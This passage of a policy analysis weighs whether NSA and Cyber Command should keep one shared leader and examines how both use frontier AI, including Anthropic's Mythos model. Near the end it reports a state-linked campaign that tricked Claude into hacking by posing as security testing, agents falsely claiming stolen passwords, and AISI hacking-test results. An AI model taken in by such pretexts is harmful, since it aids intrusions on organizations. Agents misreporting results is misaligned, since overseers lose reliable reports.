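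There is also no period of separate leadership to compare with the current arrangement. One officer has led both organizations since Cyber Command opened, and NSA's director was already running the military's offensive cyber planning before that. During the 2025 vacancy, one acting chief held both jobs.

The closest comparison is NSA's relationship with the other combatant commands, whose commanders have no authority over the agency. As deputy commander in the Pacific, Rudd was a major customer of NSA, and he told senators that its support had been "excellent". So a military command can get what it needs from NSA without sharing a leader with it.

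Supporters can reply that the Pacific command mostly needs intelligence, and that NSA can send a report to a hundred readers without losing the source. Cyber Command needs the foothold in the target's network itself, and may destroy it by using it. On this view, the shared campus explains why the two staffs talk easily, but someone still has to decide who gives way when both want the same server for incompatible purposes. That decision is quicker if the person making it is already in the building and knows both sides. The reply seems right about the hardest cases, but its importance depends on how often they occur, which the public record does not show.

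Supporters can reply that the missing comparison also counts against a split, since its advocates have no example of two leaders working well at Fort Meade, and a failed split might take years to undo. That puts a fair share of the burden of proof on those who want the change, but the Pentagon should still look at the evidence it has. Cyber Command and NSA presumably keep records of their gain/loss disputes. An outside reviewer with the right clearances could count how many reached the shared leader, how long each took, and how often the staffs had already settled the matter between themselves.

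## The case for separate leaders, and the forms a split could take

The broadest set of complaints about the dual-hat comes from the organizations around the officers who have held both jobs. In 2016 and 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked Pentagon organizations what they thought of the arrangement. According to GAO's *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), officials credited it with the benefits that the generals cite, namely closer coordination, faster decisions and more efficient use of shared resources. They also named five disadvantages:

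- Other military commands feared that Cyber Command would get NSA's help ahead of them.
- Cyber Command's heavy use of NSA's tools made it likelier that an adversary would discover them.
- The two jobs might be too much for one person.
- The arrangement caused tension between the two staffs, whose aims for a particular mission could conflict.
- Staff found it hard to understand how the two organizations shared money and other resources.

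GAO collected these opinions but did not count how often the problems arose. It sent questionnaires to 25 organizations and got 14 complete answers on the dual-hat, none from the four armed services that supply Cyber Command's people. The answers also predate Cyber Command's promotion to a full combatant command. But Cyber Command officials, and not only NSA staff who might have wanted their own director, described the tension and worried about the size of the job.

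### The judge and the two parties

Critics object that the same officer answers for both sides of a gain/loss judgment, though supporters value that officer's knowledge of both. Critics add that the results of an attack are much easier to show than the value of continued intelligence collection. If Cyber Command shuts down an enemy headquarters, its commander can tell the president and Congress about it. Nobody can say what the orders NSA would have intercepted over the following months were worth, because nobody will ever read them. This difference could gradually lead even a conscientious officer to favor attacking.

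The bias could also run the other way. Di Pane reported a worry that Cyber Command, because it developed inside NSA, approves its operations by NSA's cautious standards and so fails to deter adversaries. On this view, a split would let the command take more risks.

Whichever side the dual-hatted officer takes, the staff that loses the argument has no leader of its own to appeal the decision. A separate NSA director who thought an attack unwise could go to the Director of National Intelligence, but under the dual-hat, the NSA director is the same officer who approved the attack.

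An essay in The Cipher Brief extends this into a general argument about power. It describes a hypothetical head of US forces in the Pacific who is also the government's leading source on the Chinese threat, runs its best-funded China bureaucracy, spies on China, plans operations there and decides which information about China is secret. The essay argues that Americans would not accept this, yet the officer at Fort Meade holds a similar position in cyberspace. It says the president "deserves to have multiple, independent voices", preferably ones that disagree. It also treats some friction as justified because the United States gains so much from the internet, so the delay that Rudd and his predecessors want to avoid is partly a benefit.

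Under the dual-hat, the officer who proposes an attack also provides the main estimate of how much intelligence would be lost by carrying it out. Supporters can point out that effects operations need approval from above, but the people who give that approval rely on this estimate. Other agencies can still object, as they did in 2016.

### The 2016 campaign against Islamic State

Islamic State, the extremist group that then held territory in Iraq and Syria, recruited fighters with online videos and magazines. Defense Secretary Ash Carter pressed Cyber Command to join the fight against it. The command created Joint Task Force Ares to disrupt the networks the group used for recruiting and internal communication, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2017). The task force's first commander was Army Lt. Gen. Edward Cardon. It answered to Cyber Command rather than to Central Command, which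 was running the war, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a private group that publishes government documents. Rogers was therefore responsible for the task force as well as for NSA.

The plan began with a sketch of ISIS's media network by a task force member named Neil. In WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS*, he recalled drawing it as a bicycle wheel, with many parts tied to one hub and then to another, and called the network "a house of cards." If a few hubs held up the whole network, a small team could bring much of it down at once. The task force spent the spring and summer of 2016 preparing.

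Cyber Command launched Operation Glowing Symphony on November 10. According to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, the operators had obtained the passwords of administrator accounts at the companies that hosted ISIS's material. They used them to delete files, including battlefield video, and then changed the passwords to lock the propagandists out. An intelligence agency could have used the same passwords to read the files for as long as nobody noticed.

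The hosting companies were spread across 35 countries, many of them US allies. The State Department and the CIA wanted the Pentagon to warn those governments, but the Pentagon maintained it did not need their permission. *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (Nakashima, 2017) described the dispute as fierce. The National Security Archive's *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (2020) reports that at least one agency issued a formal "non-concur", a written refusal to agree to the plan. Cyber Command's released documents do not name the agency or explain its reasons.

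Obama's senior officials discussed the matter in a series of Situation Room meetings. The disagreement delayed the operation, but they let it go ahead. They did not settle the general question of when the military must notify an ally before acting on a server in its territory. Nakashima reported the following May that this question had passed to the Trump administration.

Carter described a different kind of objection in 2017, after leaving the Department of Defense. He wrote that whenever Cyber Command produced something useful, intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to block it, "claiming cyber operations would hinder intelligence collection". This is a clear example of the gain/loss dispute. Carter did not say which agencies he meant, and he was defending a war effort that he had led.

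Judgments of the results differ too. Cyber Command called the operation a success. Its internal assessment, which the Department of Defense released in 2020, was more modest, finding that the strikes delayed and degraded the group's propaganda by costing it time and resources. Vumetric's *Documents Describe US Cyber Command's Campaign to Hack ISIS* (2020) reports that the command also ran short of storage for the data it took, and had trouble coordinating with other agencies and getting targets approved. Rogers credited the campaign with teaching the command how to use cyber weapons as part of a larger strategy. Carter was "largely disappointed" in the command's effectiveness and thought it had never produced any effective weapons or techniques.

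The dual-hat did not make the command's largest operation up to that time a quick one, but both sides of the debate can use this history. If Carter's complaint included NSA, Rogers led both the agency obstructing the campaign and the command running it, and he had not resolved the conflict as supporters say a shared leader does. If the objections came only from elsewhere, the dual-hat could not have resolved them, because no officer at Fort Meade can overrule the CIA or the State Department.

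A split would not have made it quicker. The State Department and the CIA would still have worried about allies, and an independent NSA director would have had a separate vote. Ryan Duff, a former Cyber Command tactician, told Vice that every operation he saw went through intense review by the whole government, and sometimes by foreign partners. The episode is therefore better evidence for critics who want more independent scrutiny of attacks than for those who think a split would let Cyber Command act more freely. The administration argued seriously about allies because agencies outside Rogers's control forced it to. The delay might be shorter today, since two years later the first Trump administration made such operations easier to approve.

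### Borrowed tools and poached people

In 2017 Cyber Command still depended heavily on NSA's tools and infrastructure. NSA officials told GAO that their agency shares its methods of getting into networks with several parts of the government, but that Cyber Command used them especially often. A victim who recovers the software used in an attack may be able to reuse it.

Nextgov's *GAO* (2017) discussed this worry alongside the Shadow Brokers affair, in which an unidentified group published hacking tools taken from NSA. WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world that spring, exploited one of the leaked vulnerabilities, as did its more destructive successor, NotPetya. The affair illustrates how much damage an exposed tool can do, but it is weak evidence against the dual-hat because nobody has publicly shown that Cyber Command's use of the tools led to the leak.

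Di Pane argued that the risk comes from the close working relationship and not necessarily from the shared leader. He is mostly right, since two leaders could go on sharing tools as before. But a separate NSA director could refuse a request or insist that the command use a less valuable tool, and would have good reason to. Cyber Command would then need its own tools, which Congress already requires it to have before a split.

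Critics accuse each organization of taking the other's people or resources. Some in the intelligence world believe that Cyber Command hoards NSA's resources, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. Retired Rear Adm. Mark Montgomery, who campaigns for a separate cyber service, called NSA "thieves who steal the really high-quality cyber operators" on a press call held by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and transcribed in its *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation* (2026).

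Both complaints may be accurate, since NSA can lose the use of its tools and infrastructure to the command while the command loses its best operators to NSA. Sharing a leader does not cause either loss, because two employers on one campus would compete for the same people anyway. But the complaints persist even though the shared leader has authority over both.

Spending is harder to follow under a shared leader. NSA officials told GAO that the agency spends its own resources on capabilities for Cyber Command, and command officials replied that they track such funding as the law requires. With separate leaders, one would have to ask the other for help and agree on the price, which would at least make the exchange easier for staff and Congress to see.

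### Too much for one officer

Rudd noted in his 2026 U.S. Cyber Command testimony that NSA by itself has three roles. The officer who leads it must also direct military operations around the world, brief two sets of congressional committees and answer to two chains of command. NSA and Cyber Command officials agreed in 2017 that the work could become "overwhelming" as the command's operations grew.

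The command's operational and administrative work has grown since then. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave it control over about $2 billion of equipment purchases. Its "CYBERCOM 2.0" plan would also give it more say in how the armed services recruit and train cyber personnel. Cardon, who went on to co-chair a commission on a new cyber service, said on the June 2026 press call that the plan would logically end with one person running the command, building its force and directing NSA, which would be "three huge jobs on one person".

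The usual answer is that the Pentagon often gives one officer two posts. GAO's examples include the head of Northern Command, who also leads the joint US-Canadian air defense command, and the head of European Command, who is also NATO's top commander. Deputies also do much of the work. In August 2025 the administration named Joseph Francescon deputy director of the NSA, responsible for most of the agency's daily business. So the dual-hat probably does not leave either organization without management. But the officer cannot easily delegate judgments that require knowing both organizations well, and those judgments are the main reason supporters give for having one leader. As operations multiply, the officer must either spend less time on each conflict between the two organizations or leave more conflicts to the staffs, and a shared leader adds less in the conflicts the staffs resolve themselves.

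Some intelligence officials also object to a uniformed officer running the world's largest spy agency. That objection is older than Cyber Command, since NSA has never had a civilian director, and the agency cannot have one as long as the dual-hat remains.

Haugh's dismissal in April 2025 exposed another weakness of having one leader, because it left both organizations without a confirmed head for almost a year. With two leaders, a president who loses confidence in one can keep the other, and the Senate can confirm a replacement without having to fill both posts. A president could still dismiss both, so a split would limit the damage from one dispute but would not protect either job.

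### How to judge a proposal

In a 2019 paper for the Heritage Foundation, Di Pane argued that the only test for a split should be whether it would improve the country's cyber operations. He urged officials not to assume that a split was inevitable, and to give the armed services and intelligence committees a full plan, with costs and a timeline, before attempting one. Whatever they decided, he wanted Cyber Command to depend less on NSA, partly so that it would use NSA's tools less often.

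He worried most about employees who worked for both organizations, gathering intelligence under one set of authorities and then "flipping their hat" to carry out a military operation under the other. A split might force them to choose an employer. Replacing them would be slow. An Army general had told senators that the average operator can spend half of a six-year enlistment in training.

The demand for a costed plan is sensible, and no administration has published one. Di Pane's single test is more debatable. It gives little weight to independent advice to the president, civilian control of a spy agency, or the privacy concerns that prompted the 2013 review. Someone who values these considerations could accept a small loss in operational speed. A good plan would also have to specify the kind of split, because the main proposals address different complaints.

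### A civilian director for NSA

The simplest change would be to appoint a civilian to lead NSA and leave a general or admiral at Cyber Command. Both the 2013 review group and the Trump administration considered this. It would address the objections to military control of the agency and to the size of the combined job. It would also give the president a second adviser, whose career did not depend on military promotion.

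A civilian director could probably manage NSA's duties to troops in the field. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and, like NSA, is a combat support agency, has had civilian directors. But a civilian would still answer to the defense secretary, so disputes with Cyber Command would go to an official responsible for winning wars as well as protecting intelligence. Appointing a civilian also would not by itself address shared tools or competition for staff. A three-star officer could instead lead NSA separately, which would answer the workload complaint and keep the agency under military leadership.

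### Separate leaders first, shared units later

The Cipher Brief essay argues that the debate confuses who leads the organizations with how intertwined their teams and capabilities are. The government could appoint two leaders immediately and separate the shared units in a second phase. That would quickly address the complaints about concentrated power and workload. The appointments also wouldn't have to wait for shared staff and equipment to be divided, which officials in 2025 thought might take three years.

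In the meantime, each leader would depend on people and equipment that the other partly controlled. The essay predicts complex agreements "as both leaders fight over shared resources" and leaves open whether NSA would be willing to share. Officials told GAO that a split would require formal policies to preserve the cooperation that the two staffs had built informally. According to Haugh's account of the 2022 study, some of those agreements now exist, so this form of split looks more practical than it did in 2017.

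The law is the larger difficulty. Congress requires certification that each organization has sufficient infrastructure of its own and that Cyber Command can obtain its own tools. Under a phased split, the second leader would take office while much of that work remained undone. Officials could argue that shared infrastructure is sufficient if the agreements are firm, but a cautious Joint Chiefs chairman might not sign the certification on that basis. Unless Congress changed the requirements, the order of the two phases might have to be reversed.

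### A joint unit on the British model

Britain places the shared work in a joint unit of GCHQ, the British counterpart of NSA, and the Ministry of Defence. The government announced this unit, the National Cyber Force, in November 2020. It also includes staff from the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the government's defense laboratory. They all work under one commander, and the first commander the government publicly named was a career GCHQ official. GCHQ and the armed forces keep their own leaders, and the foreign and defense secretaries share responsibility for the force.

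An American version would be a permanent form of the two organizations' temporary Russia Small Group. NSA and Cyber Command would each have their own leader, and both would assign people to a joint unit for operations that need NSA's access. In the case of the server at the foreign army's headquarters, the unit's commander would hear from both staffs and could settle routine conflicts. Disagreements between the two parent organizations would go to their leaders, and then to the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

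This arrangement most directly addresses the supporters' fear that a split would replace cooperation with negotiation. It would also answer the complaint that one officer judges between two organizations he leads, because either parent could appeal. It would do less to ease the competition over tools, since the unit would use NSA's best ones, and it might worsen the competition for people if each parent kept its strongest operators. It also could not absorb all of Cyber Command, since many of the command's teams do work that does not need NSA's access. Britain has never had a single officer leading both GCHQ and its military cyber forces, so its experience does not show Americans how to end such an arrangement.

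### A separate cyber service

The most ambitious proposal would change who supplies Cyber Command's personnel. Critics say that none of the four services that train them makes it a priority. Montgomery argued on the press call that the services recruit for fitness and for their own needs, and that the force lacks "masters", its most skilled grade, especially people trained for both Title 10 and Title 50 work.

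In June 2026 the Commission on Cyber Force Generation, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, published a plan for a new cyber service. The commission assumed that a president had already ordered the service, so it did not consider whether the country needs one. Breaking Defense's *A Cyber Force budget would require at least $10 billion* (2026) lists 20,000 active-duty members, 3,500 to 5,000 National Guard members, and 5,000 to 6,000 civilians and contractors. These add up to about 30,000, the total in The Record's *New cyber force would cost up to $11 billion to start*, although Breaking Defense gives 33,000. The service would take 12 to 18 months to begin operating. It would have officers and warrant officers but no enlisted ranks, and it could sit within the Department of the Army or become its own department.

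The initial budget would be $10 billion to $11 billion. Joshua Stiefel, the commission's other co-chair, said little of this would be new money, because it combines the $7.7 billion already requested for cyberspace operations in fiscal 2027 with the pay of military personnel whom the existing services already employ. That calculation looks optimistic. According to the Congressional Research Service, part of the $7.7 billion goes to NSA, which would presumably still need it, and the commission would leave the existing services to defend their own networks. The Research Service also cited estimates of up to $20 billion a year to run such a service. *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force* (Lonergan and Montgomery, 2025) put the initial budget at about $17 billion.

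The plan does not by itself end the dual-hat. MeriTalk reported that Cyber Command would remain responsible for operations while the new service supplied its people. In his remark about three jobs, Cardon was warning against giving the commander another role, and on the same call Montgomery described the existing link to NSA without proposing to cut it. Lonergan and Montgomery did insist that different people lead Cyber Command and the new service, because the military normally keeps the officers who build a force apart from those who use it in operations. They also wrote that NSA would keep its own mission, budget and staff, and that it overlaps with Cyber Command in tools, training and personnel as well as leadership.

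A cyber service would therefore answer the complaint about scarce talent but not the one about a conflicted judge. It could still make a later split easier. If the service trained enough skilled operators and bought its own tools, Cyber Command would need to borrow less from NSA, and a defense secretary could more easily certify that the command could manage alone. In its first years the service might have the opposite effect, because it would draw its people from all the existing services while NSA and Cyber Command were trying to keep theirs.

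The two most recent confirmed commanders before Rudd, Haugh and Nakasone, oppose the idea. They told a National Academies committee that a new service would take too long to build, risk a top-heavy bureaucracy and cause confusion over who defends the other services' networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*. Montgomery thinks that former commanders hear the proposal as criticism of their own record. The commission has interests of its own. CSIS's *Commission on U.S. Cyber Force Generation* lists Second Front Systems, the defense software company where Stiefel is a vice president, among the project's funders. The National Academies study, which Congress ordered, is meant to compare the alternatives without assuming that a president has already chosen one.

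## What frontier AI does at NSA and Cyber Command

Most of the arguments for and against a split took shape before an AI agent could break into a network with little human help. How much AI changes them depends on how NSA and Cyber Command use it, and the evidence on that is uneven. Cyber Command publishes a budget, its leaders testify, and a few officials have spoken to reporters on the record. But almost everything known about how either organization uses AI on foreign networks comes from people who spoke anonymously about classified work.

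### Cyber Command's AI budget

Funding is the best-documented part. For fiscal 2026, Cyber Command requested $5 million to start a program for AI in cyber operations, its first dedicated AI spending. MeriTalk reported that the command moved the sum from its operating budget into a $1.3 billion research request. For fiscal 2027, it requested $138 million. Both figures come from official budget documents, but they are only requests.

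The command expects the figure to fall to $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The early money may pay for one-time setup, with other programs covering AI later, or the planners may not have looked that far ahead. Even the 2027 request is about 3 percent of the $4.1 billion the Pentagon wants for Cyber Command that year.

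The budget documents put the planned work under four headings:

- Intelligence: sorting large datasets, tracking adversaries and supporting reconnaissance.
- Offense: choosing and studying targets, planning missions and automating steps that operators now do by hand, so that the command can prepare operations faster and carry out more of them.
- Defense: analyzing malware from hunt forward missions more quickly and standardizing reports.
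- Foundations: checking that AI systems are reliable, training models and staff, and installing the software that runs AI agents.

The offensive items all cover preparation rather than the break-in itself, perhaps because preparation takes up most of the staff's time or because the Pentagon classifies the rest.

In written testimony in April 2026, Rudd went a little further, telling senators that the command was using AI in "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control". Rudd said many of its pilot projects "are having operational impacts today" but did not identify any of them. Collection and exploitation are close to NSA's own work, so the command's AI projects extend beyond attack and defense.

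The same month, Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary who is the Pentagon's Principal Cyber Advisor, told a House committee that she expected AI to take over activities in "lower risk areas" so that operators could concentrate on specialized skills (Sutton, 2026, *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*). She did not define low risk. She also said that "AI-enabled cyber effects" had already arrived, but did not make clear whether she meant American operations, foreign ones or both.

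### The chief AI officer and the joint task force

Congress pushed Cyber Command toward AI before frontier models were good at hacking. The fiscal 2023 defense authorization act required a five-year AI roadmap, and in 2024 the command set up an AI task force inside its Cyber National Mission Force. The command wants to use the fiscal 2027 money to create similar task forces elsewhere in the organization and to give staff large language models at several levels of classification.

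Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny became Cyber Command's first chief AI officer in November 2025. His interview in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) is the most detailed account by a named official. He described building systems that let operators switch between models from any vendor, including "an open-source made-in-China model" if they wanted one. He said the command was testing different levels of human oversight but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He thought existing military rules were enough to protect civilians. As an example, he described training a model "to go hack an entire country", where planners would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools. The example was hypothetical, but it suggests the scale planners are considering.

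Novotny held the post for about ten months. Ronzelle Green, a Coast Guard Reserve rear admiral who had led research and development at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, replaced him in September 2026. A command spokesperson confirmed the appointment, but accounts of what Green inherited are less certain because they come from unnamed officials. One command official told Matishak that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing", and others hoped that Green would bring the projects together.

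NSA has had a center for AI security since 2023, and Cyber Command now draws on it. Politico, citing three anonymous people, reported that Rudd had sent an internal email announcing a task force spanning both organizations. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, most of the technical expertise comes from NSA's center, while a Cyber Command officer is in charge. The task force reportedly assesses how commercial models can run safely on the most highly classified networks, but the account doesn't mention any power to certify them for use.

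The Pentagon deals with the companies separately. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

The task force is a fair example of what supporters of the dual-hat value, since one officer's email got people from both organizations working on the same problem. Two leaders could have signed an agreement to do the same, and they would have had little to argue about because both organizations wanted the models. The dual-hat would face a harder test if NSA and Cyber Command wanted the same scarce model or computing power for different work.

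Outsiders may find it harder to follow the Pentagon's AI work. In November 2026, the Pentagon renamed its central AI office the Super Intelligence Office on Trump's orders and redesigned its website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts wanted the office to share more with the public, as it had under its old name.

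### NSA's search for models

Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported that Nakasone announced NSA's AI Security Center in September 2023, in a speech warning that the US lead in AI "should not be taken for granted". Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* quotes Haugh, who described the center's public purpose as protecting AI companies' intellectual property and defending models so that people use them properly. Because its staff study how models fail and how intruders might steal them, they are also well placed to judge which models are safe on secret networks, which probably explains the center's part in the joint task force.

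NSA also wants AI for its own analysts. While promoting the effort, the agency's cybersecurity chief predicted that tasks that take days or weeks will go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

At a conference in August 2026, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wants "access to all the models" and intends to use that access, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies or the models. Access could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a copy on government machines, or borrowing one to test the security of classified networks. These arrangements differ greatly in how much the company can see and how easily it can withdraw the model. Kosiba also promised that a person would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complies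 with the law.

Under an executive order of June 2026, NSA's director also decides, after consulting other government offices, which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify for a voluntary program. Developers in the program can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A separate national security memorandum that month told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay. Rudd therefore helps decide which models deserve scrutiny as hacking tools while leading the two organizations with the most obvious use for them. Splitting the roles would leave that decision with NSA's director and put Cyber Command under someone else, but some overlap would remain because NSA would still use the models itself.

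### The five mission centers

Rudd's reorganization of NSA gives artificial intelligence one of the agency's five new mission centers. Nearly all the public detail about it comes from unnamed current and former officials. NSA did not respond to Matishak, and most other coverage relies on the Washington Post article that broke the story on September 13.

The heads of the new centers were to submit their plans by the end of September, and the centers were to start work in mid-October, according to the Post's sources as summarized in *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026). Rudd was considering outsiders to lead some of the centers, and a former official claimed that the agency was "begging people to come back, especially leaders". Matishak's sources said Rudd had already chosen several of the heads, including the head of the AI center.

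One former official told the Post that Rudd had admitted the leadership did not know how to carry out the change and would therefore "rush into reversible decisions". One current and one former official told Matishak that Rudd and Kosiba expected to "break things" and adjust as they went. The two accounts support each other, though they may have come partly from the same people.

NSA's past reorganizations give reason to doubt the January 2027 target. Rogers began the last one of this size, called NSA21, about a decade ago and allowed two years for it, but a former official told the Post that the broader effort remains unfinished. NSA abandoned a later plan, EVO25, that would have merged offices. On October 6, about a week before the new centers were due to open, Nakasone called the current overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success depended on "how you implement the change", according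 to Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*. The reporting up to then covers the plan and not its results.

The plan's effect on NSA's tie with Cyber Command is still unclear, but one detail gives a clue. Tailored Access Operations, NSA's elite hacking unit, is expected to move into the global intelligence center rather than under combat support, which serves the military, or cybersecurity. The people who create the accesses that Cyber Command borrows would then work for a manager whose job is intelligence. That manager would have a reason to refuse requests that put a source at risk, and Rudd would have to overrule him to approve them. The combat support center might push for approval, since its purpose is to serve commanders. If the plan holds, conflicts between spying and fighting would come up inside NSA before Cyber Command got involved.

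The reorganization will also complicate any future split, because Congress requires proof that each organization can operate with its own infrastructure. That proof will be harder to produce while NSA is moving its hackers, AI staff and military support into new units on a schedule its leaders expect to revise.

### NSA and the Mythos model

The clearest case of frontier AI in use at Fort Meade involves Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and in early 2026 it was renegotiating its contract with the Pentagon. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Pentagon officials recalled that Anthropic first presented 25 pages of restrictions, which were reduced to two pages over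 months of talks. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without ultimate human control.

Hegseth refused, arguing that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use the missiles it sells, and that elected governments and their officials, not company executives, should decide how the country fights. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Some defense officials also feared that a company that set its own conditions might be unavailable when the military needed it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, added in May that the department had been wrong to depend so heavily on one supplier.

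Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held to the two limits, and the company denied that it would be unreliable. It argued that some uses are dangerous enough for the maker to prohibit by contract, even where the law allows them. Both sides had a serious point, since a military cannot easily plan around a supplier's veto, and a company that has already handed over a general-purpose tool has few ways to limit its use except the contract.

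In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred the military from using its products and put pressure on contractors to drop them too. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

Two months later the company unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to only about 40 organizations. On April 19, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported, citing two anonymous sources, that NSA was one of them. One source said use was spreading within the department. Neither could say what NSA was doing with the model. Most of the other organizations with access were using it to look for flaws in their own systems.

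White House chief of staff Susie Wiles personally approved the exemption, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Part of the reported reason was that intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run the latest models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older ones. The contract then being finalized would bar the model from processing Americans' data, and it reportedly left out the "any lawful use" wording that had ended the earlier talks. If that account is right, NSA accepted a condition close to one the Pentagon had refused.

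#### Engineers at Fort Meade and the June limits

In early June the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use. Later summaries of the article differ on whether NSA was using the model in offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes NSA as doing so and leaves only the engineers' role unclear. A Ukrainian summary by Сизов (2026), *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, treats it as unclear whether NSA was using either the engineers or the model in hacking operations. The more cautious reading is safer, because having engineers adapt a model for offense shows that NSA intended to use it that way, but not that it had done so.

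Later that month the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, citing national security, and the company had to pull back their release. The controls cut off foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had built the models. Two people familiar with the matter told Defense One that parts of NSA were also losing access, although one thought the agency might keep earlier versions under existing arrangements (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The administration lifted the controls about two weeks later without a public explanation.

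Senator Warner had set off online speculation about the model that month. He said Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, Defense One reported. A US official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same correction. So an unnamed official confirms that Mythos found flaws in classified American systems during a test, but the claims about how many systems it got into and how fast rest on Warner's memory of a conversation.

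#### "Experimental" use against foreign networks

Current and former officials told The New York Times in August that NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the military's own defenses and to look for potential weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Tests were under way to see whether the model could hack into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official argued that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

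This is the strongest public evidence that NSA has turned a frontier model toward foreign targets, but it comes from anonymous officials, some of whom wanted to defend the exemption. "Experimental" could mean running the model against a laboratory copy of a foreign network, probing the real one, or something in between. Probing the real network could alert the target, a danger that laboratory tests don't carry, since they risk nothing abroad. None of the reporting describes an attack that damaged anything.

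Meanwhile, the rest of the department was removing Anthropic's products. Officials told the Times that almost every military system that had used Claude on classified networks had switched to other models. In mid-July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's software from weapons and control systems by September 1, but within a month it told them they could wait. A Pentagon official said that the delay was temporary and that the ban was absolute.

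NSA is part of the Defense Department, yet it used a tool that the defense secretary had banned elsewhere as a security risk. The practical defense is that the agency had to find flaws in military networks before a foreign power did, and senior NSA officials argued that this would be far harder without Mythos. But NSA's use of the tool is hard to reconcile with the department's claim in court at the same time that the company's products endanger national security, and it suggests that the real dispute was over who sets the terms of use.

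Rudd leads both organizations, but the reported exemption names NSA, and nothing public establishes whether Cyber Command's own teams may use Mythos. If NSA used the model to find a flaw in a foreign network, the ban on Anthropic's products would presumably not cover the flaw, and NSA could pass it to Cyber Command like any other intelligence. Separate leaders could share it too, but someone would have to ask for it, and the request would leave a record of how an attack came to depend on a barred tool.

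The June interruption was also some evidence for Michael's warning about relying on one supplier, though not in the way he meant, because the government's own export controls caused it rather than Anthropic. An operation that uses a model on someone else's terms can lose access for reasons unrelated to the operation, which helps explain why Novotny wanted his operators to be able to change models quickly.

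### How much of an intrusion an agent can do

Mythos matters to this debate because AI agents now do so much of the work of breaking into networks. Anthropic published the best-known estimate of their share in November 2025, when it described an espionage campaign by a group that it assessed with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state. The group tricked Claude into taking part by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. It targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

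Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's work. Agents surveyed the targets, looked for security flaws, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted what they found. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion to pick the targets, approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, approve the use of stolen passwords and decide what to take.

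The percentage measures the agents' share of the work, and a team that gives an agent nine-tenths of the work may still make every decision that matters to a general or a lawyer. The agents also made mistakes. They sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check their results. Anthropic was investigating the misuse of its own product and did not release the technical evidence that outsiders would need to check the estimate.

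The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models and has no product to sell. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 the institute gave Mythos Preview a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

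The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model, so the result is a better guide to how well an agent can break in than to how well it can stay hidden. Cyber Command might accept setting off some alarms in an operation meant to shut a system down the same day, but NSA may want to read a server for years, and an intruder that sets off alarms has largely failed at that.

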